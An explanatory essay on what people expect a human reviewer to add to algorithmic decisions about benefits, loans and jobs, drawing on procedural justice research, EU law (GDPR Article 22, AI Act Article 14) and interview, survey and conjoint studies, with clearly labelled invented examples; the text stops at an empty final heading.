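# What people think a human reviewer adds to an automated decision

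## What a human reviewer does and what people may expect of one

Public bodies, banks, employers and schools use algorithms to decide, or to help decide, who gets a benefit, a loan, a job or a school place. Many also involve a person in the process. A human reviewer is a person who examines an algorithm's output, before or after it takes effect, and has the authority to change it. People often rate a decision as fairer when a reviewer takes part, and European law gives decision subjects, the people the decisions are about, a claim to a reviewer in some situations. It is much less clear what people believe the reviewer contributes. The possible contributions differ enough that an organisation could fully provide one and still disappoint people who had hoped for another.

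### Five beliefs about one official

In an invented case, Marta Keller cleans offices and claims housing benefit. The benefit office's system checks every claim against payroll records and refuses hers because her March pay was above the limit. She writes to object, and an official opens the file. She might hope for any of five things, depending on the details of the case.

- *Error correction* is the belief that a reviewer notices and fixes the algorithm's mistakes. The payroll record belongs to a different Marta Keller, and the official spots this.
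- *Individual judgement* is the belief that a reviewer weighs context and exceptions the algorithm leaves out. The record is hers and the figure is right, but it includes back pay for the winter, and in an ordinary month she earns well below the limit. Nobody built the system to ask about back pay.
- *Mercy* is the belief that a reviewer may be more lenient than the rule or score requires. Marta earns eleven euros too much every month and no exception covers her. The official lets the claim through anyway, because otherwise she will lose her flat.
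- *Accountability* is the belief that others can ask a reviewer to justify the decision, and can blame or punish the reviewer for it. The official signs the letter, so that Marta's lawyer and the official's own manager know whom to question.
- *Respect* is the belief that consideration by a person honours one's dignity, whatever the outcome. The official reads her letter and refuses the claim for the same reason the system did, and Marta still thinks the office has treated her properly.

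Marta's letter is an example of *voice*, the chance to put one's case to whoever decides. Voice is more a feature of the procedure than of the reviewer's character, and it can be relevant to several of the five beliefs. The letter may be how the official learns of the back pay, and having someone read it may matter to Marta even if it contains nothing new.

Error correction, individual judgement and mercy are easy to confuse because in Marta's case all three end with the claim granted. Error correction assumes that the system reached the wrong answer by its own rules. Individual judgement means looking beyond those rules at her whole situation, which can also count against her, since an official may find savings that the system ignored. Mercy can only help her, and it assumes that the system applied the rule correctly. If the office bought better software, more reliable record matching would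 leave fewer errors to correct, and a new field for back pay would cover something that now needs individual judgement, but neither would help someone hoping for mercy.

A reviewer can also provide one of the five without the others. Suppose the office sends Marta's file to a clerk in another city who compares names and dates of birth and never misses a mix-up. The clerk does not see her letter, is not allowed to consider anything outside the record, and has no leeway over the limit. The clerk works under a staff number that the office keeps secret and corrects the file without telling her. This clerk provides full error correction but none of the other four. Conversely, a head of department who signs a thousand refusals unread is answerable for all of them but corrects no errors, and a courteous official who hears Marta out and then confirms the refusal without opening the record offers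 her respect at most.

Legal writing tends to use a shorter list. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) review the arguments that connect human oversight with fairness and find three: people can offset an algorithm's errors and biases, bear responsibility where a machine cannot, and bring empathy and a sense of context. They illustrate the third with a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of an undiagnosed condition or of younger siblings to look after, and extends the deadlines. The example involves at least three of the beliefs. Finding the cause takes individual judgement. Extending the deadlines may be mercy, or it may be what a sensible rule would have required anyway. Talking to the student shows respect, which the student might value even if the deadlines did not change.

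### Where the reviewer stands in the process

What an official can add depends a good deal on when she receives the case. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements, advisory and supervisory control.

Under advisory control, the algorithm produces a score or a recommendation, and an official decides every case before anything happens to the decision subject. How much she adds depends on how she uses the algorithm's assessment. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) reports a vignette experiment, which randomly assigns people to different versions of a short scenario and compares their ratings. The experiment includes two versions of advisory control. In one, the official treats the algorithm's assessment as one more piece of information. In the other, she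 relies on it more often than not, and so in practice delegates most cases to the algorithm. Her formal authority could be the same in both, so an outsider reading the office's rules might not be able to tell which version was in use.

Under supervisory control, the algorithm decides and a person monitors it and can stop or replace its decisions. The supervisor may review every decision or only those in which the system reports low confidence. The second design suits error correction as long as the system reports low confidence when it is wrong. It would not have helped Marta in the version with the back pay, because the record was complete and gave the system no reason to report low confidence.

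A third kind of reviewer hears appeals after the decision has taken effect. She has the best access of the three to the affected person's own account, because cases reach her through an objection. But she sees only cases where someone objected. People rarely appeal against a benefit granted by mistake, and some of those wrongly refused give up before they reach her, so appeals mainly correct wrongful refusals, and only for people who persist.

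In all three arrangements, the reviewer's characteristic act is to override the algorithm, which means making a decision that differs from its output. A reviewer who never does this may have checked the outputs and found nothing wrong, or may not have checked them at all.

The choice of arrangement probably matters more in government than in business. Yurrita and colleagues point out that citizens cannot switch to another public administration the way unhappy customers can leave a company. They also note that officials who deal directly with the public have always adapted general policies to the person in front of them. An algorithm sorts people by which side of a boundary they fall on, so any correction for individual circumstances comes after the decision. On this view, human intervention in the public sector is meant to give officials back the discretion that automation took from them.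 The argument rests far more on the value of individual judgement than on the need to correct errors.

### Fairness, legitimacy and why procedure matters

*Perceived fairness* is how fair people rate a decision or procedure, whatever its measured accuracy or bias. Computer scientists often use "fairness" for something they can calculate, such as equal rates of false positives across groups, but a system could pass every such test and still seem unfair to claimants. Psychologists also distinguish the fairness of outcomes (distributive fairness) from the fairness of how a decision-maker reaches them (procedural fairness). Adding a reviewer changes the procedure, though people may welcome it for the outcomes they expect.

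*Perceived legitimacy* is how far people think that a decision-maker has the right to decide and that others ought to obey. It can differ from perceived fairness. Marta may think the refusal unfair but accept that the office had the right to make the decision. She may also win her claim but think that a computer has no right to decide who can pay the rent. Perceived fairness and legitimacy usually rise and fall together, however. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a line of research by the psychologist Tom Tyler in which people who see a procedure as fair are more willing to regard the authority as legitimate and comply with it. The *legitimacy gain* is the rise in perceived fairness or legitimacy when an organisation adds a human reviewer to an automated decision.

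Research on procedural justice offers two main explanations of why people care about procedure apart from what they get out of it, and these lead to different expectations about reviewers. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied ways of settling disputes in the 1970s, thought that people value a procedure for the control it gives them over the outcome. Someone who has to leave the verdict to another person may still want a say in what evidence that person hears, because it makes a good result more likely. Tyler and E. Allan Lind argued in the 1980s that people also treat a procedure as a sign of their standing in the group. On this view, people judge whether they count as full members by whether an authority takes trouble over their case or handles it carelessly or dismissively.

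The two accounts differ most over a hearing that cannot change the outcome. Suppose a courteous official listens to Marta for half an hour but has no power to reverse the refusal. If she wants control, she has wasted the half hour. If she cares about standing, the hearing may still raise her opinion of the office, though it may lower it if she finds out that the hearing was for show. The accounts also differ over machines. Someone who wants control has no reason to insist on a human if a second program would accept the same evidence and catch the same mistakes. Wanting standing is a reason to prefer the official, but not a decisive one, because the organisation might show its regard for her by paying for half an hour of someone's time, whether or not it matters that the official is human.

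Both accounts could be partly right. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Tyler and Justin Sevier in which fair procedures increased legitimacy partly because they led to more accurate outcomes. That is closer to what Thibaut and Walker would expect.

Tyler and Steven Blader later divided procedural fairness by content into two components. *Quality of decision-making* is how authorities reach a decision: whether they are neutral, aim at accuracy and are open about what they do. *Quality of treatment* is whether they treat people with dignity and respect. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach explain that people may infer something about their status from both components, because an authority that decides someone's case sloppily also shows how little she matters to it. The two components therefore do not correspond neatly to control and standing, and evidence that people care about accurate decisions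 does not settle the matter in favour of Thibaut and Walker.

Tyler and Blader were not writing about algorithms, and the placement of the five beliefs and voice below is an interpretation.

| What the reviewer or procedure offers | Decision-making or treatment | Why it matters to someone who wants control | Why it matters to someone who wants standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Decision-making | Wrong refusals turn into grants | The office took care over her case |
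| Individual judgement | Decision-making, with some treatment | More facts can count in her favour | The office sees a particular person |
| Mercy | Fits neither well | The outcome improves directly | Unclear: leniency can express regard or mere whim |
| Accountability | Mostly decision-making | Fear of blame makes officials careful | The office owes her an answer |
| Respect | Treatment | It does not, on its own | It is the main thing she wants |
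| Voice | Both | Only if it can change the result | Even if it cannot |

Mercy conflicts with neutrality, which is one of the marks of good decision-making. An official who waives the limit for Marta is not being neutral, and the neighbour whom another official refused over the same eleven euros might rate the whole procedure as less fair for that reason. So a belief that reviewers show mercy could raise the ratings of people who imagine themselves as claimants and lower those of people who imagine themselves next in the queue.

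### What European law provides

Two European laws give human reviewers a formal role. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, says in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or significantly affects them. The right does not apply if the person has expressly consented, a contract makes the processing necessary, or a law authorises it.

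When an automated decision is based on contract or consent, Article 22(3), in the regulation's *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, requires the organisation (the "controller") to provide "at least the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", along with the rights to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Marta's claim would probably fall outside this provision, because benefit decisions usually rest on a statute, which must itself lay down suitable safeguards. PANELFIT, a European project that wrote guidelines on data protection, holds that those safeguards should include at least the same three rights. It adds, drawing on guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, that the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including whatever the person has supplied.

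Voice is the expectation that Article 22(3) meets most explicitly. The right to contest a decision suggests error correction, and the guidance about weighing what the person adds suggests individual judgement. Accountability has a weaker basis, since Article 22(3) requires the organisation to provide a reviewer but does not require the reviewer to give reasons. Nothing in the wording suggests mercy, and it does not mention respect, although Yurrita and colleagues report that legal scholars defend human intervention as a protection of human dignity as well as "an antidote to machine error".

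This wording may change, because the European Commission proposed a wider revision of digital legislation in November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The campaign group EDRi (2026) described the proposed Article 22 as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' governments then discussed a compromise draft in the Council that appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The proposal was still going through the legislative process in March 2026.

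The second law, the EU AI Act, addresses the system's design. Article 14 requires providers to build systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The consolidated text of July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 14* marks no amendment to the article. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it in any given case, and halt the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong, so the drafters evidently did not expect error correction to happen by itself.

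None of this is binding yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's summary. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows limits on Article 14 for some products covered by safety legislation where that legislation gives equivalent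 protection.

Article 14 is mainly about correcting errors. It lets the overseer disregard an output "in any particular situation", which allows individual judgement but doesn't require it. The overseer's duties concern the system and its risks. The article doesn't give the person subject to the decision a chance to speak to the overseer, so it doesn't provide for voice, and it covers respect only to the extent that respect is a fundamental right. Like the GDPR, it makes no provision for mercy. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the Act does not regulate liability directly, but that it will affect who has to answer when something goes wrong, because it assigns oversight duties to providers and to the organisations that use their systems. They conclude that the Act only partly puts the hopes of non-discrimination, accountability and empathy into practice.

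## What people say in their own words

Several groups of researchers have had people talk or write freely about automated decisions, then sorted their remarks into themes to find out what they expect of a human reviewer. Individual judgement comes up in nearly all of this material. Mercy and accountability come up less, and often in remarks about something else.

### Holiday landlords and city inspectors

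In July and August 2023, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let homes to tourists, nine in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and the rest in Portugal, Germany, Canada and the United States. Each host read an invented news story in which their own city adopted an AI system to help enforcement staff investigate reports of illegal holiday lets. They also saw the description of a real system from Amsterdam's public register of algorithms. Amsterdam proposed that system in 2019 to rank citizens' reports by risk, but had not put it into use by the time of the study. The interviewers asked about the benefits and drawbacks of such a system, but not about what civil servants would add. The news story had already given civil servants a role, so the hosts did not have to come up with the idea of involving a person.

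| What hosts said | Hosts (of 21) | Closest belief |
|---|---|---|
| Civil servants can correct the system's errors | 8 | Error correction |
| Civil servants see the "shades" of a case and complete the picture | 8 | Individual judgement |
| An AI cannot take in context or let owners discuss and argue | 6 | Individual judgement, with voice |
| A good decision-maker shows care, commitment and consideration | 5 | Respect |
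| Civil servants should show empathy and politeness | 3 | Respect |

The rows overlap. For example, one host wanted someone to check the output because databases go out of date and a house may have an old licence, but also wanted owners to have a chance to defend themselves, even if some would lie. Yurrita and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts, and their sample was so small that a gap between eight mentions and five could easily be chance.

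Thirteen hosts praised the system's capacity to process data, twelve mentioned efficiency, and nine thought it could find patterns that people miss. The hosts mostly wanted civil servants to make up for particular weaknesses in the system.

No host in the published results said they hoped an official would overlook a breach, perhaps because saying so to a researcher comes close to admitting to an illegal let. Nor did any host mention accountability as something that a person provides. Hosts did want to see proof and to know which rule they had broken, and 20 of the 21 judged the decision-maker's integrity by the grounds for the decision. But an automated system could satisfy them by stating the rule and the evidence in a letter that no person had to sign.

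### More than a percentage

People who complain that an algorithm leaves things out may want a person to look at the case, or they may just want a better algorithm. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues heard both views in the study they report in *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (2018). They asked 19 people in a small British city to think aloud as they read 15 short cases. In each case, a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, taken them off an overbooked flight, or frozen their bank account.

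One participant pointed out that a borrower might have failed to repay because they had suddenly become terminally ill. Another thought that the organisation could find out that people were fine by asking more questions, "or just make the algorithm more complicated". That participant wanted the decision to consider more of the person's situation but did not need a human reviewer to do so. The same participant also complained that an automated system gives "no sense of negotiation".

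Improving the software would not resolve other complaints. A participant who read about an automatic rejection for promotion said sarcastically that it "really makes you feel like a valued employee". Another objected to reducing a human being to a percentage. These remarks come closest to being about respect. However, Binns and colleagues give no counts, and none of the cases involved a human reviewer. The remarks show what participants missed, but not that a reviewer would supply it, and the clerk in another city who only compares names and dates of birth would not.

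A much larger set of answers comes from the German Internet Panel, a random-sample survey of the population. In July 2021 respondents read scenarios about banking, hiring, unemployment and early release from prison. A computer program either decided alone, made a recommendation to a person who decided, or processed data for that person. Respondents rated how fair this was and then explained their first rating in writing. Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, analysed 3,697 of these explanations. They could interpret 3,404 and gave each up to five of 23 codes.

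The most common theme, in 745 answers (22 per cent of those coded), was that every person is unique and that nobody can infer one person's behaviour from other people's. People mentioned the limits of data in 600 answers. One respondent worried that a program would hold three years without work against an applicant who had been ill with cancer or on parental leave. In 513 answers people wrote that only humans should decide about humans, and in 388 they asked for a conversation in which everyone involved could speak.

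Individual judgement comes up often here too, but many of these respondents wanted more than a reviewer usually offers. People who think individuals cannot be compared at all are objecting to the score itself, so a decision by an official who sees the score only partly meets their objection.

The code for human deciders, which covers 513 answers, is the most directly relevant to human reviewers. But it is one of the least informative about what people want them for, because it combines several beliefs. Some respondents thought that only a person can approach another with proper respect and understanding. Others relied on professional experience, felt that a program lacked compassion, or wanted someone to hold responsible.

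When people mentioned errors, they worried mainly about the data. People mentioned false or manipulated data in 252 answers and outdated data in 225, but pointed out that algorithms can get things wrong in only 40. The Dutch and Spanish hosts were also concerned about old records. In 404 answers, people said that algorithms are useful aids as long as a person stays in control and makes the final decision. This may imply that the person would correct errors, although some of these respondents were thinking of responsibility.

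Some respondents did not think a person would improve decisions. They mentioned human prejudice in 96 answers and the objectivity of algorithms in 169. In 32 answers, fewer than one in a hundred, respondents expected the person in charge to accept the program's recommendation uncritically, for example because of time pressure or because following the computer protects the employee. People rarely raised anything like automation bias unprompted, although a reviewer can correct errors and exercise individual judgement only if they are willing to disagree with the machine.

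### Leniency, favours and luck

People asked for leniency most openly in the workshops that Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues describe in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020). In late 2019 the researchers met 60 people in groups of twelve in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each three-hour workshop began with a long presentation on AI. Participants then discussed scenarios about stroke diagnosis, job screening, credit scoring or law enforcement, and chose between systems that traded accuracy against explanations, appeals or oversight.

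Participants valued being able to ask a human decision-maker for a different decision even when the data are accurate and the decision follows the rules. The researchers introduced the term *negotiability* for this. A British participant who worked in social housing thought that a chatbot could tell tenants how to pay their rent, but that a tenant who couldn't pay would always need a person. An American imagined a child falling out of a tree and leaving the family with huge medical bills. Making allowance for such a bill could be individual judgement or mercy, like the teacher's extended deadlines.

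One American liked the idea of a banker in the Old West who lends money as a favour because he trusts the applicant and knows the family. Another had called a credit card company twice on the same day and received two different answers from people with different temperaments. Woodruff and colleagues interpret this variation as another way to get a favourable decision. A few participants preferred a less accurate system for some purposes because they thought its decisions would be easier to overturn.

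Thibaut and Walker had this kind of control over outcomes in mind. But, like mercy, it conflicts with neutrality, because a claimant who keeps calling until someone kind answers gains an advantage over one who calls only once.

Participants did not see people as clearly more accurate than AI. In their summary of the discussions, Woodruff and colleagues list both humans and AI as "mixed" on accuracy, explanations and the chance to challenge a decision. They list only humans as good at negotiation, subjective judgements and the "human touch". Participants saw little need for a person when the facts were clear, such as when a reliable photograph showed an illegally parked car. The researchers acknowledge that their presentation probably influenced some of the qualities participants mentioned, and they give no counts.

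Elsewhere, respondents rarely mention mercy. Szafran and Bach have no separate code for it, even though one of their four settings was early release from prison, where it seems likely to come up. One respondent called decisions by a computer program "inhumane, not compassionate", and another thought it unfair to hold past foolishness against someone. But others wanted less mercy from everybody, including one who saw no reason to release anyone early.

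People may not mention mercy because researchers usually ask them about fairness, and leniency can look like the opposite of fairness. They probably also find it easier to ask for understanding than to admit they want the rule waived. One of the holiday landlords wanted to talk to someone who could understand the landlord's fears, which could have been a wish for attention or for a lighter decision.

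### Someone to answer for the decision

The German answers have no separate code for accountability either, but respondents mentioned it while making other points. One objected that the program releases a supervisor from responsibility, and another wanted a human being to make the final decision and be responsible for it. In the workshops, people connected accountability mainly with explanations, which could expose discrimination in job screening. They also wanted humans to audit the system from time to time. An organisation could provide explanations and audits without having anyone reconsider an individual case.

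Accountability is far more prominent in submissions to the Australian government, which invited comments on a proposed AI ethics framework in 2019. One of the framework's eight principles, contestability, was that people affected by an algorithm should have an efficient way to challenge its use or output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 published submissions that touched on contestability. Most came from universities and the private sector, so they are a poor guide to what the public thinks.

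Many submitters started from the imbalance of power between organisations and the people affected by their decisions. They wanted a right to challenge decisions so that people could hold decision-makers to account and obtain a remedy, such as a new decision or compensation. One group of academics argued that responsibility should fall on the people or institutions with the power to act on the problem. Robo-debt, Australia's automated system for reclaiming welfare payments, shows why that power matters. Lyons and colleagues recount that a tribunal overturned individual debts, but its rulings did not stop the government from using the system, and the government conceded that the system was unlawful only after a class action.

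Some submitters wanted the reviewer to be human. One claimed that everyone has a right to have a person make the final decision. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, wanted a right to human review even where a person had made the original decision with an AI system's help. Few submitters considered whether procedures designed for human errors and biases would suit decisions by algorithms, which may be opaque and too numerous for reviewers to keep up with. Lyons and colleagues suggest that the submissions show a degree of "humanity-fetishism", meaning a view of human decision-makers as unique and special.

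The label "sentimental" fits the bare claim of a right to a human decision better than it fits the rest of the submissions. Submitters wanted remedies, someone with the power to grant them, and a way to discover failing systems, none of which is sentimental. Familiar review bodies may also be good at their work. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists wanted to keep the existing bodies for medical complaints because those bodies have experience with complex and sensitive cases.

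Lyons and colleagues accept that existing procedures may be the best ones, but they also suggest that people may prefer what they know or may not have imagined alternatives. They add that human review can serve dignity and quality control, and that people may want it because they distrust algorithms. Some submitters saw problems with human review. National Australia Bank, for example, warned that a person who remakes a decision can introduce bias and make results harder to reproduce, although a bank may have its own reasons to be wary of appeals.

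The argument is weaker where it moves from "someone must answer for this" to "a person must reconsider my case", because a head of department who signs refusals without reading them is still answerable for them. A research centre at the University of Queensland thought it mattered little whether a person or an algorithm had made a decision, and cared more about the basis for the decision and the ability to appeal.

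### Counting mentions

How often people mention a belief depends heavily on what researchers ask them. The Australian government asked about a right to challenge decisions, and submitters wrote about accountability. According to Szafran and Bach, Bankins and colleagues (2022) asked people why a decision made them feel respected or disrespected, so respect was bound to come up. In the German survey, respondents insisted on a human decider more often when the program had decided alone, and asked for a conversation more often when the decision was punitive, such as a dismissal. A different mix of scenarios could have changed how the themes ranked.

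Researchers have even more influence when they write the possible answers in advance. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a study for the American research organisation RAND Corporation, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) gave a representative sample of 5,000 Americans two stories. In one, a company turned down a well-qualified job applicant. In the other, a state agency wrongly refused benefits to an unemployed person on suspicion of fraud. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to read that either humans or an algorithm had made the decision. Respondents judged the algorithm more harshly on fairness, accuracy and transparency, but there was no consistent difference on bias. Treyger and colleagues conclude that concerns about accuracy and transparency more likely explain the lower fairness ratings than concerns about bias.

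However, those were among the few reasons the survey offered. The researchers had picked bias, error and lack of transparency because these featured in policy debates. Their questions about the decision process did not cover respect or mercy, and the benefits story contained an obvious mistake. In the German free-text answers, the fallibility of algorithms came up 40 times and their lack of transparency 25 times, both near the bottom of the list. Part of the gap comes from how the reasons were defined, since worries about false or outdated data are also worries about accuracy. The countries and scenarios also differed. Still, someone who read only the American survey would probably overestimate how readily people think of these two reasons unprompted.

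Free answers can also understate what people care about, because a concern may not occur to them at the time. Treyger and colleagues also asked respondents whether they would take legal action over the decision, and respondents were slightly more likely to say they would against an algorithm than against a human. So people may care about accountability even though few mention it in free answers.

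Standard rating questions can also miss concerns that people would raise themselves. Binns and colleagues dropped some questions about dignity and voice after early tests, partly because the questions seemed too specific to humans to apply to a computer. Participants who thought aloud still complained about the lack of interaction.

Even counting mentions perfectly would not show which belief produces the legitimacy gain. The German respondents gave a rating first and explained it afterwards. Some will have reported what moved them, while others may have looked for a respectable reason for an impression they already had. A sincere and common belief can also make no difference to the rating. If nearly everyone says that officials catch mistakes but also thinks that good software catches just as many, adding an official does not raise the rating through error correction. A belief that one person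 in ten holds strongly, however, could raise the average noticeably.

To find out, researchers have to change what people believe about the reviewer and see whether the ratings change too. They could tell half of a group of claimants like Marta that the official can correct the record, and the other half that the official can only read their letters and reply politely. If both halves rated the procedure as equally fair, error correction would have contributed little to the ratings, even if many of them had mentioned it. The experiment that followed the holiday-rental interviews partly tested this by varying whether a civil servant took part at all.

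## What people choose when offered different kinds of review

People who tell an interviewer that they want an official to hear them out don't have to say what they would give up for it. Similarly, Lyons and colleagues found that only a few of the Australian submissions on contestability mentioned the extra time and money that human review takes. Researchers can learn more by offering people a choice between two kinds of review and sometimes attaching a longer wait or a higher fee to the more appealing kind.

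### How researchers weigh one feature against another

The usual method is a choice-based conjoint experiment. Respondents repeatedly choose between two processes, shown side by side and described by the same list of features. A computer sets the value of each feature at random, so processes with a human reviewer are on average no faster, cheaper or more accurate than those without one. If respondents still choose them more often, the reviewer must be the reason.

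Suppose Marta's benefit office asked claimants to choose between processes that differed in who reviews a refusal and how often the system wrongly refuses a claim before any review. The table shows invented results for how often claimants chose each process when it was offered.

| Invented numbers | System wrongly refuses 1 valid claim in 10 | System wrongly refuses 3 valid claims in 10 |
|---|---|---|
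| An official reviews refusals | 76% | 52% |
| A second program reviews refusals | 52% | 20% |

Averaging across each row shows that claimants chose processes with an official 64 per cent of the time and processes with a program 36 per cent, a difference of 28 percentage points. Averaging down the columns shows that cutting wrongful refusals from three in ten to one in ten made the same difference, so in this invented office, having an official rather than a program affected choices as much as a large gain in accuracy.

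The official adds 24 points where the system makes few mistakes and 32 where it makes many. We would expect this difference if claimants want her to catch mistakes, since she has more to catch when the system makes many. If they wanted her to treat them with respect instead, the two gaps should be about equal.

### Loans and jobs

*What's the appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) used a conjoint experiment to find out how people in the position of rejected borrowers would want a lender to review the decision. People preferred review by a human, a chance to take part and a timely result. But the type of review and its speed mattered more to them than the reviewer's identity, according to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026).

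A human reviewer may add little if she works from the same material as the algorithm. If the payroll record belongs to another Marta Keller, an official who makes a new decision from that record alone will refuse the claim again. In 2021 Lyons and colleagues asked whether a reviewer could rely on the information the algorithm used.

Wang and colleagues give a fuller set of weights. They recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States, and each chose eight times which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be judged by.

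| Feature of the hiring system | Change in how often people chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, rather than AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, rather than AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | +15.6 |
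| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

In the hiring study, the human carried more weight than any other part of the procedure, which seems to contradict the loan study. The difference may come from the person's role. In the loan study, a person reviewed the algorithm's decision, while the largest weights in the hiring study went to a person who made the original decision. When Wang and colleagues offered a person who would only review rejections, the weight was a little over half as large. People may care more about who makes the decision than about who reviews it, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

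In the top two rows of the table, respondents valued having the AI screen first only three points less than having a person decide every case. This is surprising, because no human sees the applicants the AI rejects. The human at the end therefore cannot correct the AI's worst mistake, which is screening out a qualified person. Perhaps respondents assumed that they would pass the screening, or did not think through what the words meant. If they did understand the arrangement, most of the value they placed on human involvement did not depend on the human being able to correct that mistake.

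### Whether mistakes make a person more valuable

Wang and colleagues tested whether people want an appeal because it corrects errors, using the same approach as the study with the invented benefit office. Their systems wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If people do want an appeal for this reason, they should want it more when the system makes more mistakes.

The value people placed on the appeal, the option of a human from the start and the bias audit changed little between the lowest error rate and the highest. A result that failed to reach statistical significance would not have been enough to show this, because a study can miss a real change. The researchers therefore set a margin of five percentage points before examining the data and tested whether the change in each feature's value stayed within it. All three changes did, and those for the appeal and the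 human option also stayed within a stricter margin of three points.

Errors could still have a small effect, since three points is about a fifth of the appeal's total weight. But if people valued an appeal only for reversing wrongful rejections, its weight would probably change by more than three points, because there would be three times as many wrongful rejections to reverse at the highest error rate as at the lowest.

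The value of having a human decide did not rise with the error rate either. It was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20 per cent and 23.9 at 30 per cent. The evidence for the drop at 30 per cent depends on the statistical model, so the safest reading is that there was no increase. People also had a small preference for a human who decides every case over one who sees only the applicants who pass the screening. In a comparison they had not planned in advance, Wang and colleagues found that this preference did not grow with the error rate, even though only the first human can accept an applicant whom the AI would reject.

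Some respondents may have thought the error rate described the AI alone, in which case they should have valued a human more as the rate rose. Others may have thought the rate already included the human's corrections. For them, a human could not reduce it any further, so they must have preferred the human for some other reason. On either reading, error correction is a poor explanation for why people preferred a human.

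Wang and colleagues offer other explanations for their results on appeals. Applicants may trust an appeal less as errors increase, because they think an employer with a bad system probably runs bad appeals too. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Either belief would hide a real wish to have errors corrected. The researchers think the results are consistent with people valuing procedure partly for its own sake, but acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate concern for standing and dignity from distrust of unaccountable systems.

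A wish for individual judgement would also fit. An applicant with an unusual career may want a person to read her file no matter how rarely the system fails by its own standards. Self-interest would fit too. Most job applicants expect to be rejected, fairly or not, and a second chance with someone they might persuade is worth having whatever the error rate.

### A reviewer who can be talked round

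This last motive is central to *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023), which tries to explain why people generally prefer a human, rather than a second algorithm, to review an algorithm's decision. Its theory is that people want control over the process because it improves their chances of a favourable outcome, and that a human reviewer gives them more control because they see humans as easier to influence than algorithms.

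In an online study, Lyons and colleagues found that people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. They also found that people valued interaction with a reviewer because it lets them influence the reviewer and ensures understanding.

The first finding fits the theory, but it is a correlation between a personal trait and a preference. People who like to be in control may also differ from others in ways that affect how they feel about machines, such as being less willing to trust anything they cannot question. People's reasons for wanting interaction support the theory more directly, because one of them is influence, as Thibaut and Walker would have expected.

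Control may also appeal to people when it does little for the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) describes an online experiment in which 66 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision fully. The share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the recommendations. People dealing with a benefit office or a bank cannot adjust the output themselves, as these participants could, so an official who will listen may be the closest they can get to control.

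The belief that a human can be influenced doesn't match any one of the five beliefs about reviewers. Marta might have at least three reasons for wanting an official she can influence.

- She may want to explain the back pay, which calls for individual judgement.
- She may be over the limit every month and hope for mercy.
- She may simply be good at talking to officials. She is articulate, she cries easily, or her cousin works in the building, and she expects to do better than a claimant with the same income who has none of these advantages.

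In all three cases she picks the human reviewer and the hearing, and she might sincerely give the same reason, that a person would listen. The preference for understanding suggests she wants individual judgement, or respect if she wants someone to understand her whatever they decide. But a claimant who wants special treatment also needs the official to understand her situation, or at least her version of it.

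The reasons matter because they affect other people differently. If the official counts the back pay properly, every claimant with back pay can expect the same. But where places are limited, as in university admissions, an applicant who wins over a reviewer may get a place that would otherwise have gone to someone else. A university that offered everyone an approachable human reviewer might give applicants what they prefer but make admissions less fair.

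A simple choice between human and algorithm can't separate the reasons, but a conjoint experiment could if researchers described the reviewer's powers more exactly. One reviewer might be able to consider new facts but not waive the limit, while another could waive the limit but not look beyond the file. Researchers could also ask some respondents to choose the process for themselves and others to choose it for a rival. People who want individual judgement on principle should want it for the rival too, whereas people looking for an advantage should prefer the program for the rival.

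### What people will accept in exchange for the human

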